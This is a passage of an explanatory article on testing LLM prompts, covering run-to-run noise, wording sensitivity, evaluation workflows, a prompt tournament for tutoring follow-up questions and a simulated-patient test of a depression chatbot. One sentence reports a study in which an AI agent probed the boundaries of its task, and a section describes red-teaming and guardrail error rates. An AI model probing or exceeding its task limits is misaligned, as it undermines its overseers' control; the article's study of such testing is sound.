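# Designing, testing and red-teaming prompts for language-model components

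## What prompts for language-model components are and why they are tested

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Most people know prompts from chat windows, where they can read the answer and rephrase their question if it disappoints them. Developers also write prompts that customers never see, and build them into software that may send them to a model thousands of times a day without anyone reading the replies first. Such a prompt and the model that receives it form a component, a part of a larger system that does a single job by sending the prompt to the model and passing on the output.

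A customer writes on an energy supplier's help page that her bill has doubled and that she is moving out on Friday. The first component, a router, assigns the message one of four labels. Ordinary program code uses the label to fetch the matching help articles. An answer writer then drafts a reply from the message and the articles, and a safety check receives the draft and returns "send" or "block". This safety check is a guardrail, the developers' term for a separate check that can block the user's input or the model's output.

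The router's prompt might read:

> You sort messages from customers of an energy supplier. Reply with exactly one word: billing, outage, moving or other. If a message fits two labels, choose the more urgent one. Message: {message}

Everything before the customer's words is the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The whole text is a prompt template, a prompt with gaps that the software fills in for each case. Here the only gap is in curly brackets. The answer writer's template would be longer, because it would describe the readers and the tone, tell the model to rely only on the supplied articles, say what to do when the articles don't contain the answer, and perhaps include two or three sample answers.

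The router's prompt does not settle which label to give the customer's message above, which fits two about equally well, yet a colleague who read the prompt would probably approve it. If the router picks "billing", the answer writer gets articles about tariffs, and whatever it writes about moving house will be thin or made up, however good its own prompt is. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026), a position paper, argues that the properties that matter in such a chain cannot be seen by looking at a single prompt. The paper also cites the case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a refund policy that its support chatbot had invented.

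There is a more basic difficulty, though, which is that nobody can tell by reading even one prompt how it will behave.

### The same prompt, run twice

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that even then, commercial services can give different outputs for the same prompt.

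The differences arise because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Providers process requests in batches whose size varies with traffic, and the batch size affects the order of the arithmetic. The blogger Willison (2025) quotes the company's conclusion that this varying load is the main reason for the differences. A rounding error that changes one token can change the rest of the answer, because every later token depends on it. According to msuiche, in *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, the company's researchers sent one request 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Some developers can no longer set the temperature at all. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting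 Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of removing patients' details from medical notes, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the temperature setting.

How much this matters depends on the job. On exam-style questions it hardly matters at all: *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports five runs of each combination of model and prompt, with standard deviations between 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points. Open-ended jobs look very different. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer comments and the same question ten times over, for three questions such as what the top three complaints were. They then compared the runs pair by pair. If one run returns K₁ themes, another returns K₂, and M of them match in meaning, the "theme churn"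 is

1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂),

which is 0 when everything matches and 1 when nothing does. Two lists of five with a single theme in common have a churn of 0.8. The average for Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.765, and that was with a prompt chosen from three candidates for its low churn. When the researchers had the same model work from a stored list of themes, with each comment already assigned to them, churn fell to 0.104. So the remedy was a different design, and better wording had not supplied it. They add that stability is not correctness, since a system can repeat the same wrong answer.

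On tasks between these extremes, most answers stay the same when the test is repeated, but some change. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of models that operate particle-physics software, 49 of 280 model-task combinations both passed and failed across five repeats.

A developer revising a prompt can mistake this noise for progress. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of whether models can back medical claims with exact quotations, reports scores from three rounds with an identical configuration. On one measure, GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3 percent, then 68.8, then 66.7. A developer who had changed a sentence of the prompt between the first two rounds would have attributed the 8.5-point gain to that change.

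### Small changes of wording

Research in 2023 suggested that how a prompt is written could greatly affect a model's accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept a prompt's words the same and varied only its formatting, such as whether a colon or a dash followed "Passage", whether text was in capitals or lower case, and whether a line break or a space separated fields. They sampled ten formats for each of 53 classification tasks and measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst. The median gap was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for the open model LLaMA-2-13B. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and extra training on following instructions. Other early work found gaps of similar size when the whole prompt varied, including a 45-point gap between the best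 and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, listed in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026).

Two years later Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of this came from the scoring. Earlier studies had often compared the probabilities a model gave to the listed answer options, or searched its reply for an exact string, and both methods can mark a right answer wrong because its form is unexpected. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve differently worded templates for each benchmark. They scored the replies with an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and assessed whether the two answers meant the same. On one set of science questions, the small model Gemma-2 scored between 25 and 90 percent under the old method,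 depending on the template. Using the judge reduced the standard deviation across templates from 28 points to half a point.

This is a strong result, but it does not solve the problem for components. Human annotators checked the judge by marking 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 73 percent of the questions, so at least one template changed it for roughly one question in four. An average can stay the same while individual answers change in both directions, and the customer of the energy supplier gets an individual answer. The form of the answer also matters. If the router replies "This is a billing question," an LLM judge would call that correct, but a program that expects one word could not process it. Strict matching is a flaw in how a benchmark measures answers, but in a pipeline the next piece of software often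 requires it.

Newer measurements also suggest that the effect has shrunk more for some changes than for others. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. Typos, split words and similar damage lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points in the worst case for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5 running with minimal reasoning. Paraphrases lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points, but GPT-5's by 5.7. Each variant ran only once, so some of these losses may be run-to-run variation. Typos still matter because customers make them and developers forget to include them in test messages.

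A prompt's wording can also affect more than accuracy. A safety check can fail by blocking harmless text or by passing harmful text, and *Safety-Flag* (2026) shows that wording can shift the balance between these errors in small models. With the original prompt, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97 percent of the harmless items in one benchmark. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reduced this to 33 percent. On another benchmark, Gemma-2-9B flagged too much before the same swap and missed 46 percent of the harmful items after it. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of AI agents working through files on their own, one model probed the boundaries of its task on about three turns per run under one wording and on almost none under another.

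The evidence is mixed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 questions about what to protect first (for example, a dog or a watercolour when it starts to rain) and found no statistically reliable shift in answers between the original questions and checked paraphrases. The paper notes that this does not show arbitrary rewording to be harmless. Taken together, the evidence suggests that a careful paraphrase usually doesn't change how current models respond but occasionally does, and a developer can't tell from the wording alone when it will.

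### The same prompt on another model

Developers may keep using a prompt after the model they wrote it for has changed. Providers update and withdraw models, and a team may switch to a cheaper one. There is little reason to expect the prompt to work as well on the new model. Sclar and colleagues found that how well a format worked on one model only weakly predicted how well it worked on another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points under one format, a different format reversed the order by at least two points about 14 percent of the time. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, a single alteration to the questions changed the ranking of six open models in 63 percent of cases. A team that picks a model by trying its existing prompt on several candidates is partly measuring how well that prompt suits each model.

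The model can also change without anyone on the team deciding to change it. In the best-known measurement of this, which Dingler reports, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy on one fixed task fell from 84 percent in its March 2023 version to 51 percent in the June version. Both versions had the same product name. Dingler therefore counts the model's identity as part of the prompt, so changing the model changes the prompt even if the wording stays the same.

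### How people write prompts

If developers cannot tell how a prompt will behave by reading it, they have to run it. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) is the classic study of how carefully people do this. The researchers asked ten people who were not AI experts to use a tool named BotDesigner to improve a chatbot that coaches a cook through a recipe. The tool let them work systematically by collecting conversations with a baseline chatbot, marking the typical errors, changing the prompt, and checking which errors remained across the stored conversations.

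The participants mostly worked opportunistically instead. They noticed an error, tried a fix, and moved on once the chatbot behaved correctly in the current conversation. They took one good reply as proof that an instruction worked, and they expected the model to respond to instructions as a person would. The evidence is limited because the study covered only ten novices using a model of that period, and today's models follow plain instructions far better. But concluding too much from one good reply is a human habit that better models don't correct.

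Experience alone does not seem to solve this problem for professionals. Dingler cites a study by Liang and colleagues of twenty professional developers, in which even those who had written dozens of prompts did not develop a reliable sense of how a model would react. In *Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts*, Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues (2025) surveyed 74 software professionals in May 2025, just over half of them in Germany. More than 85 percent refined their prompts at least sometimes, usually because the output contained made-up content or missed a requirement. Sixty-eight percent said they stopped when the output was "good-enough", which the survey did not define. Only 11 percent regularly reused prompts, and 46 percent never did. Thirty-four respondents followed no guidelines, and three followed standards set by their organisation.

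The survey respondents were mainly describing prompts for their own work, such as generating code or fixing bugs, where they look at each result and can throw it away. Trial and error is sensible under those conditions. It becomes a problem when the same people use it to write prompts for a component, where nobody checks every output. The survey does not show how many do this. More recent evidence is even more limited. *From Prompting to Engineering* (De Martino, Broccia and colleagues, 2026) describes practice as still largely informal, but that description is based partly on a workshop discussion among six people.

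Dingler suggests that cost explains the lack of testing. Automated tests of ordinary code cost next to nothing to run, so programmers run them after every change. Testing a prompt costs money each time, and the number of model calls is the number of test cases, times the number of repeats needed to average out the noise, times the number of calls in the chain. With two hundred messages, five repeats and three components, testing one revised sentence takes 3,000 calls, whereas trying it once in a chat window costs almost nothing. Dingler presents this as a hypothesis still to be tested, but it would explain why people who know better keep testing by eye.

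### A working sequence

The more methodical approach borrows from software testing and machine learning. Developers start from principles, draft a prompt, assemble test data, score the results and revise the prompt. Outsiders then attack it before the developers release and monitor it. Developers often return to earlier steps along the way.

Developers start with principles because a prompt has to encode some view of what a good output is. For a tutoring component, that view can come from research on how students learn; for the energy supplier, it might come from the rules on handling complaints. The developers turn the principles into a draft prompt and then need inputs to test it on. Real messages are best, but a new service has none, and privacy rules may prevent the use of existing ones. Teams therefore often rely on synthetic test data, which is written by a model or by developers instead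 of collected from real users. Single messages are not enough to test a component that holds a conversation, so the team can set up an artificial user, which is a language model told to play a user, to generate whole conversations.

Before revising anything, the team should divide its test cases into a development set, which developers look at while they revise the prompt, and a held-out set, which they keep unseen until the prompt is finished. They then use the held-out set to estimate how the prompt does on new inputs. The split guards against a larger form of the BotDesigner participants' mistake. A developer who adds a line to the router's prompt for each message it gets wrong will eventually reach a perfect score on those messages, but that score will be very weak evidence of how the prompt will handle next week's messages. Dingler calls this "manual overfitting". Once the team revises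 the prompt in response to results on the held-out set, that set becomes a second development set.

Scoring the router is easy because a program can compare its label with the right one. The answer writer's free text needs a human reader or an LLM judge. A judge is also a model with a prompt, so the points above about noise and wording apply to it too, and its users have to check its verdicts against human ones, as Hua and colleagues did. They also have to decide what the judge is measuring. Compliance, which tools such as PromptPex test, means that an output obeys the rules stated in the prompt, but an output can comply without being correct. For example, a reply can be polite, short and drawn only from the supplied articles, and still give the customer the wrong moving-out date.

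Once developers have scores, they can revise the prompt one change at a time. They rerun the whole development set after each change, because the fix for one message may cause a regression, a behaviour that worked before the change and fails after it. They can also run an ablation, which means removing one part of the prompt and measuring what changes. Old prompts tend to contain lines in capital letters whose purpose nobody remembers, and an ablation shows whether such a line still affects the results.

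All of these tests are limited by what the prompt's writers imagined might go wrong. Red-teaming addresses this by having testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, so that its developers can fix the faults. Outsiders are useful because they do not share the developers' idea of a normal customer. Some testers work through a fixed list of hostile inputs. Others use adaptive testing, adjusting each attempt to the system's last answer, much as a real attacker would.

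Developers can then use a threshold to decide whether to release a new version. Dingler sketches one for a component that summarises support tickets. A new version may go out only if its output has the required format at least 99.5 percent of the time, its severity ratings agree with a written rubric on at least 97 percent of 114 reference tickets, and it does no worse than the previous version. The 97 percent requirement allows three disagreements. The test is crude, and because output varies between runs, a borderline version might pass one day and fail the next. But it gives developers a definite standard for judging whether a version is worse, which they can't get from their impression of a few replies.

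Monitoring continues after release because customers start asking about new things, the provider changes the model, and colleagues edit the prompt. In May 2025, for example, an unreviewed prompt edit at xAI made its chatbot Grok post off-topic replies in public. In Dingler's sketch, the team refreshes the reference tickets every month from real traffic, so that recent failures become test cases. The team also needs to keep some old cases and their scores. Without them, the developers would notice a drop in performance like GPT-4's in 2023 only as a rise in complaints, and they couldn't tell whether the customers, the prompt or the model had changed.

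## Prompts built from learning theory: follow-up questions for students

Psychologists and teachers have debated for decades what makes a question useful to a learner, so developers have many theories on which to base an educational prompt. In *LLM Prompt Evaluation for Educational Applications*, Holmes, Coscia and colleagues (2026) wrote five prompt templates based on these kinds of theories and had judges compare the results with those of a template already in use.

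Their component is part of an online textbook. At the end of each page, the student writes a summary, and a scoring model checks whether it covers the main ideas. If it doesn't, a program called STAIRS picks a passage the student seems to have skimmed, based partly on how long it stayed on the screen. The language model Llama 3 asks a question about the passage, and the student rereads it and answers. Llama 3 then asks one follow-up question before the student revises the summary. The study concerns only that follow-up question. Every template has the same five slots: the book's title, a short description of the book, the passage, the first question and the student's answer.

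### From a theory to an instruction

The researchers drew the aim of each new template from learning theories and its form from a catalog of prompt patterns by White and colleagues. Prompt patterns are reusable solutions to common problems in writing prompts. The persona pattern gives the model a role, such as an expert mathematics tutor. The context manager pattern specifies what the model should consider and leave out. The cognitive verifier pattern has the model break a problem into parts before it responds, and the alternative approaches pattern has it give several ways of doing the same thing.

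| Template | Idea behind it | Patterns | Part of the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (already in use) | Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of thinking skills from recall upward | persona, context manager, cognitive verifier | "engage with the text at different cognitive levels" |
| Socratic Guide | adults learn best when they direct their own learning | persona, context manager | "encourage metacognitive reflection" |
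| Scaffolding Expert | help should start just beyond what the learner can do alone | cognitive verifier, context manager | "build from their current understanding" |
| Connection Builder | constructivism: learners build new knowledge out of what they already know | context manager, alternative approaches | "draw on their personal experience or prior knowledge" |
| Strategic Reading Coach | metacognition: learners should watch and steer their own thinking | persona, context manager | "reflect on their reading strategy" |
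| Comprehension Monitor | learners should check and regulate their own understanding | cognitive verifier, context manager | "help the user to evaluate their understanding" |

The Scaffolding Expert is the clearest example of a learning principle turned into an instruction. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for the tasks that a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. To work in that zone, a tutor first has to find out what the learner already understands. So the template has the model identify the key concepts in the passage, then the level of understanding in the student's answer, then any gaps or misconceptions. Only then does the model ask about the most critical gap or misconception.

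Suppose a student has read about inflation and answers that prices rise because shopkeepers get greedy. The analysis should lead the model to identify what is missing, perhaps the amount of money in circulation, and to ask a question that starts from the shopkeeper, such as why customers would go on paying the higher price. A prompt that only asked for a supportive tutor would leave both to chance. Even the fuller prompt loses part of the theory, because a teacher finds a learner's zone of proximal development by helping and watching what happens, while the model has only one short answer to go on.

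### The tournament

The researchers ran the templates on real conversations from three deployments of the textbook. They report 120 conversations, but their breakdown adds up to 119: 93 from paid crowd workers reading about economics, 17 from university students reading about psychology and 9 from college students learning to program. The eight judges all came from the team that develops the textbook. For each comparison, a judge saw a conversation and two follow-up questions from different templates, then picked the better question or skipped the pair.

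Judges used three criteria. The output should be a direct question, without a preamble such as "Here is a follow-up question". It should build on the first question and the student's answer, and respond sensibly to a lazy answer. It should also suit adults by respecting them, linking the text to their experience and getting them to reflect on how they read. Judges made 213 decisions, weighing the criteria together without scoring them separately.

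Chess organisers have long used Elo to rank players from results like these. It gives each player a single number and adjusts it after every game according to how much the result differed from what the ratings predicted. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, called it a fundamental weakness that Elo treats all ratings as equally precise. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on chess-playing language models, points out that a player's rating after three games looks the same as one after three thousand.

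Glicko-2, the system that Holmes and colleagues used, keeps three numbers for each competitor: a rating, a rating deviation for how uncertain the rating is, and a volatility for how erratic the results are. These usually start at 1500, 350 and 0.06. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025) describes the range within two deviations of the rating as a 95 percent interval, which for a newcomer runs from 800 to 2200.

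Here is what one decision does, using the formulas in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Templates A and B are both new, and a judge prefers A. Glicko-2 works on a smaller scale, on which 173.7 rating points count as 1, so the deviation of 350 becomes φ = 2.01. The opponent's uncertainty leads to a discount,

g = 1 / √(1 + 3φ² / π²) = 0.67,

and the expected result for A is

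E = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(μ_A − μ_B))) = 0.5,

where μ_A and μ_B are the two ratings on the smaller scale, which are equal at this point. The comparison adds information worth g²E(1 − E) = 0.112 to the 0.246 that A started with (1/φ², after a tiny correction for volatility). The new squared deviation is 1 / (0.246 + 0.112) = 2.79, which makes the deviation 1.67, or 290 points. A's rating goes up by

2.79 × g × (1 − E) = 0.93,

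or 162 points. A now stands at 1662 and B at 1338, each with a deviation of 290. If both had started with a deviation of 50, the same decision would have moved A by only 7 points.

With the new numbers, the formula for E gives A an 80 percent chance of winning the next comparison, even though one judge has made only one choice and the 95 percent intervals of the two templates still overlap for most of their length. A win probability from such a system therefore means little unless the deviation, or at least the number of comparisons, is reported with it. Holmes and colleagues report the number of comparisons for each pairing but not the deviations.

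Glickman designed the system for players whose skill changes, whereas a fixed prompt on a fixed model doesn't improve with practice. This mismatch matters less than how evenly the organisers spread the comparisons, because with an uneven spread the ranking depends partly on the choice of rating method. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compares four rating methods on human votes about language models. On a data set where each model had between 501 and 529 match-ups, all four predicted new results about equally well. On another, where the number ranged from 954 to 30,416, their prediction scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 (1 is perfect), and the method that predicted best was not the one that best preserved the order in the votes.

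### The winner and the Connection Builder

The tournament's schedule was very lopsided because the software was designed to save the judges' time by repeatedly matching the two templates with the highest current ratings.

The Strategic Reading Coach won, with an estimated 81 percent chance of beating the runner-up, the Scaffolding Expert, and between 94 and 100 percent against the other four templates. The result against the runner-up has the most support, with 55 comparisons. If the coach won about 81 percent of those, the margin of error would be roughly 10 points either way. The coach had 14 comparisons against the third-placed Baseline and only six in total against the remaining three templates. Of the 217 comparisons in the results table (four more than the text counts), 91 were between the Baseline and the Comprehension Monitor, a one-sided pairing that the Baseline had an estimated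 100 percent chance of winning. That pairing was judged so often because the Baseline was ahead early on.

The percentages aren't very consistent with each other either. If every template has one fixed strength, the odds should multiply along a chain of comparisons. The coach's chance of beating the Baseline rounds to 100 percent, or odds of at least 199 to 1, and the Baseline's 77 percent against the Connection Builder is about 3 to 1. The coach should therefore be favored over the Connection Builder by more than 600 to 1, but the reported 94 percent is only about 16 to 1. Glicko-2's discount for uncertainty explains part of the gap but, with the usual starting values, can't explain all of it. The order of the top three looks credible, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

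Holmes and colleagues attribute the coach's win to its combination of the persona and context manager patterns. But the Socratic Guide combined the same two patterns, and the coach had an estimated 98 percent chance of beating it. The Scaffolding Expert and the Comprehension Monitor also share a pair of patterns, yet one came second and the other lost heavily to the Baseline. So the patterns alone can't explain the ranking. The judges were told to give credit for getting students to reflect on their reading strategies, and the coach's template asks for that, so part of its lead may simply come from matching the judges' instructions.

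The same objection makes the Connection Builder's poor result more interesting, because the criteria also gave credit for connecting the text with prior experience. Its template came from constructivism, one of the best-known theories in education, yet it had an estimated 6 percent chance of beating the coach and 9 percent of beating the Scaffolding Expert. Holmes and colleagues conclude that a sound theory does not guarantee a good prompt, so developers have to test. That seems right, since a developer choosing a template by its theory could easily have picked this one. However, the evidence that the template was among the worst is thin, because it appears in only 16 of the listed comparisons, two of them against the Baseline and none against the Comprehension Monitor. The result also doesn't count against constructivism, since the template is only one attempt to put the theory into fewer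 than 200 words for one model. It may have done poorly because students who have just failed a summary don't yet understand enough of the passage to connect it with anything, but nobody tested that.

### What the judges could not see

No student answered the questions that the judges compared, so the study can't show whether the winning template helps anyone learn. The judges knew the textbook and its aims well, so their opinions about what should help are still useful. The textbook already scores summaries automatically, so the team could run a better test by assigning templates to students at random and comparing how many pass after revising.

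The judges may also have disagreed more than a single winner suggests. Holmes and colleagues don't report how often the judges agreed, but a later tournament for the same textbook measured agreement. In *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (Coscia, Duwal and colleagues, 2026), 12 people who build educational software each judged 30 pairs of replies from five templates, this time for the message that ends the conversation and sends the student back to the summary. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.40, below the usual threshold of 0.67 for reliable judgments.

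For half of the pairs, the screen also showed automatic warnings about 20 possible faults, such as a claim that the passage does not support. With the warnings, agreement rose to 0.49, but no template clearly won. Without them, the judges had chosen one template 50 times and the next best 38 times. With them, those two tied at 43 and a third got 42. The template that led without the warnings had the most faults of the five by the automatic count. The second ranking isn't necessarily the correct one, because the warnings came from other models and some judges distrusted them. Still, experienced judges using the same criteria ranked the prompts differently when they saw the warnings.

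Another problem is that judges used the skip button both when two questions were equally good and when both were unacceptable. This probably does little harm to the ranking. When Tang and colleagues left ties out of the rating updates on three sets of chatbot votes, predictions got slightly better, apparently because ties often result from easy questions and so are weak evidence about the models. But for a developer, "both unacceptable" is the most important verdict a judge can give, because a template can win the tournament even if all the templates are bad. Teams that use this method should count these verdicts separately.

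Holmes and colleagues tested only Llama 3 and warn that other models might respond differently to the same patterns. They suggest entering combinations of prompt and model as competitors, which would be a sensible precaution, since Sclar and colleagues found that prompt formats transfer poorly between models. However, the number of pairings would grow quickly. Six templates on three models would make 18 competitors and 153 possible pairings, compared with 15 pairings in the original tournament.

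### Taking the prompt apart

The tournament ranked six whole templates that differed in theory, patterns, wording and length (the Baseline had 374 words and the others between 117 and 192), so a developer can't tell from the ranking which part to keep. Finding that out would require changing the parts separately.

In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) tested a prompt by removing parts of it. They used 75 short scenarios from sessions in which parents helped their children use Lynnette, a program that teaches equation solving. A language model had to suggest what the parent might say next. The full prompt contained the equation, the conversation so far and five further items: the child's correct steps, the child's errors, the program's suggested next step, the hints on display and the skills involved. They removed each of the five in turn,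 which made six versions of each scenario, including the full prompt. Three models produced 1,350 outputs in total.

To see whether a removal mattered, Borchers and Shou converted each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and tested whether the outputs differed more than chance would explain. In 14 of the 15 combinations of item and model, including all those with GPT-4o and the smaller Llama3-8B, the outputs did not change significantly. The exception was Llama3-70B, whose suggestions changed when the child's errors were missing (p = 0.035). Borchers and Shou conclude that the models adapted only marginally to the tutoring program's information about the child.

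The test is probably too strict to support that. It estimates chance by shuffling all the outputs and pairing them at random, so most random pairs come from different children working on different equations, while the real pairs come from the same scenario. A removal is therefore detected only if it changes the output about as much as switching to another child's problem would. Eleven of the 15 p-values are above 0.9, as one would expect from a test this strict. The single positive result is also weak, since 15 tests at the 5 percent level would produce a false positive more often than not.

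Even with a better test, removing one item at a time can hide an item's usefulness when the model can get the same information elsewhere. The hint and the suggested next step overlap, so a model missing one can use the other, and a capable model can work out the next step from the equation alone. It can't work out what the child got wrong, so if any of the five items was going to matter by itself, the errors were a good candidate.

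The study also scored quality, using a classifier trained to rate tutors. It approved 68 percent of Llama3-8B's responses to errors, 55 percent of GPT-4o's and 47 percent of Llama3-70B's, with margins of error of 11 to 14 points. But Llama3-8B produced the required three suggestions only 35 percent of the time, while the larger models did so more than 90 percent of the time. It typically suggested asking the child to explain their thinking, which is good teaching but isn't specific to the child or the equation. All three models are old, so their scores have little bearing on current models.

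Verhees, Huth and colleagues (2026), in *clickBrick prompt engineering*, took the opposite approach, building prompts up from a bare question. Their component reads admission notes from a German psychiatric ward and decides whether each of 12 kinds of symptom is present. The researchers started with a simple question, such as whether the patient shows symptoms of depression, and added "bricks" to it: a role (an experienced psychiatrist), a definition of the symptom, a few labelled examples, and a request to think step by step. They also tried a more elaborate reasoning prompt with an instruction to reflect. Three raters labelled 100 cases to provide the correct answers. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on patients with and without the symptom, so a model that always answers "no" gets 50 percent.

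The open model Llama-3.1-70B averaged 56.2 percent with the worst prompt for each symptom and 82.8 percent with the best. That gap of more than 26 points is the study's main result, but it overstates the method's benefit because the candidates included prompts with deliberate typing errors, which came last for five of the 12 symptoms. The fairer comparison is with the bare question, which scored 76.4 percent. The average gain over the bare question was about 6 points, but it varied by symptom and reached 23 points for sleep problems and 10 for depression.

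Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped most often, giving the best result for seven symptoms and one statistically level with the best for three more. For aggression and self-harm, a prompt with three examples did significantly better. For suicidality, no prompt did better than the bare question. The elaborate reflection prompt, which had done well in earlier research, came last for three symptoms. Verhees and colleagues reported no separate gain for the role or the definition and could not derive a general rule from the results. They found the method most useful for identifying prompt components that seemed to help but didn't.

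Hardly any of this mattered on the other model, GPT-OSS-120B, where the best prompt beat the bare question only for depression. OpenAI trained that model to reason before it answers, so asking it to think step by step adds little. Such requests in prompts inherited from older models are good candidates for an ablation. The bricks may still be worth the effort for the many components that run on small, cheap models.

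Adding bricks one after another can also miss interactions, because the effect of each brick may depend on those already in place. Examples might improve a bare question but add nothing once the prompt includes a definition. To separate such effects, the researchers would have to test every combination, which for four optional bricks means 16 prompts. With 12 symptoms and 100 cases, a single run would require 19,200 model calls.

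A more serious weakness is that the researchers had no held-out set and reported each best prompt's accuracy on the same 100 cases they had used to choose it. They did run a check on a larger group, using the extracted symptoms to predict the discharge diagnoses of 1,692 patients. Balanced accuracy was 76.2 percent with Llama's best prompts and 71.9 percent with its worst, and for GPT-OSS the figures were 76.4 and 74.7 percent. But this check again compared the best prompts with the worst, so it doesn't show how much of the gain over the bare question would remain on new notes.

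## Testing a prompt on simulated patients: a chatbot for young people with depression

The component that Holmes and colleagues studied asks only one question, so judges could compare its output one message at a time. A chatbot that leads a whole therapy session has to be tested on complete conversations, but a team can hardly collect those by trying an unproven draft prompt on young people with depression.

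Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, tested their chatbot on patients played by a language model. The chatbot delivers behavioural activation, a treatment based on the idea that people who feel low give up activities they used to enjoy, which makes them feel lower still. The therapist helps the patient plan such activities and carry them out, so that activity and mood begin to improve each other.

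### From a script to a prompt

The team's existing chatbot, Cady, followed fixed dialogue paths using messages people wrote in advance. Psychotherapists helped turn its behavioural activation module, condensed from three sessions to one, into a German system prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The prompt has six parts. The format instructions require the model to write a marker each time it changes phase and a stop marker at the end. The identity section casts the model as Cady, an empathetic, humorous and curious coach for people aged 14 to 29. Under the constraints, Cady must keep each message to 30 words or fewer, urge users with suicidal thoughts to seek help immediately, and politely decline unrelated requests. The task description sets the goal of producing a personal activity plan. The fifth part gives instructions for each of seven phases (introduction, psychoeducation, finding activities,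 planning activities, problem solving, positive reinforcement and closing), and the sixth is a complete example session.

The instructions for each phase are specific. In the introduction, the model asks the user to rate their mood from 0 to 10, has them recall a happy memory or a video that cheers them up, then asks for the rating again and explains any change. The instructions are followed by a good sample dialogue and a bad one, labelled with its errors, in which Cady skips the ratings and starts the therapy immediately.

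In early tests, the team let the model follow the user wherever the conversation went, which is one reason to replace a scripted chatbot with a language model. Team members played the users, and psychotherapists assessed the results. With more freedom, the model gave inconsistent replies and adhered less closely to the protocol, so the developers fixed the order of the phases and left only the wording within each phase to the model. They added the markers because the chatbot sometimes skipped or rushed phases, and they repeated the format instructions at the end of the prompt because it stopped following them in long conversations.

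The lead author's dissertation, *Personalizing Mental Health Chatbots for Young People* (Kuhlmeier, 2026), includes an English translation of the prompt. The translated prompt contains at least two conflicts. According to one line, the model should write the marker for phase 1 when phase 1 is complete, but according to another, it should end phase 1 by writing the marker for phase 2. Several sample messages are also far longer than the 30-word limit in the constraints. The study includes no ablation, so it's hard to say whether either conflict did any harm. Such conflicts are easy to miss in a prompt this long, even after many revisions.

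### Forty-eight invented patients

The researchers built their artificial users from four vignettes, short case descriptions that a clinic at the University of Greifswald uses to train psychotherapists. They identified seven characteristics to vary through a literature review and conversations with clinicians. Depression severity, age group and gender have three levels each. Willingness to disclose personal information, openness to suggestions, dominance in conversation and attitude to mental health chatbots have two each, which gives 3³ × 2⁴ = 432 possible combinations.

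Each level corresponds to a few sentences in the user's prompt. Kira, for example, is 29, has lost her job as a paralegal, lies awake until dawn and sometimes thinks about ending her life. Other sentences make her talkative, dominant and open to suggestions, but critical of chatbots.

To check severity, the researchers had each artificial user fill in the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire on nine symptoms of depression. Each answer is scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 27. They counted 5 to 9 as mild, 10 to 19 as moderate and 20 to 27 as severe, and replaced any user whose total fell outside the intended range. They then drew 48 of the users that passed, keeping the seven characteristics roughly balanced. They based the number on how many transcripts ten clinicians could read if each spent one to two hours. GPT-4o then played both the chatbot and the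 patient.

### What the clinicians found

The ten clinicians, two licensed psychotherapists and eight advanced trainees, had not worked on the chatbot. They scored the transcripts on the Quality of Behavioral Activation Scale, which researchers also use to check how faithfully human therapists deliver the treatment. It has 14 components, each scored from 0 to 6. A score of 3 counts as satisfactory, though nobody has validated that threshold for chatbots.

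The average across all components was 4.03, and 13 of the 14 averaged above 3. The two strongest and the two weakest were:

| Component | Mean score | Sessions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing mood | 5.42 | 47 of 48 |
| Planning activities | 4.98 | 45 of 48 |
| Encouraging the user to observe how activities affect mood | 3.02 | 30 of 48 |
| Explaining positive reinforcement | 2.92 | 27 of 48 |

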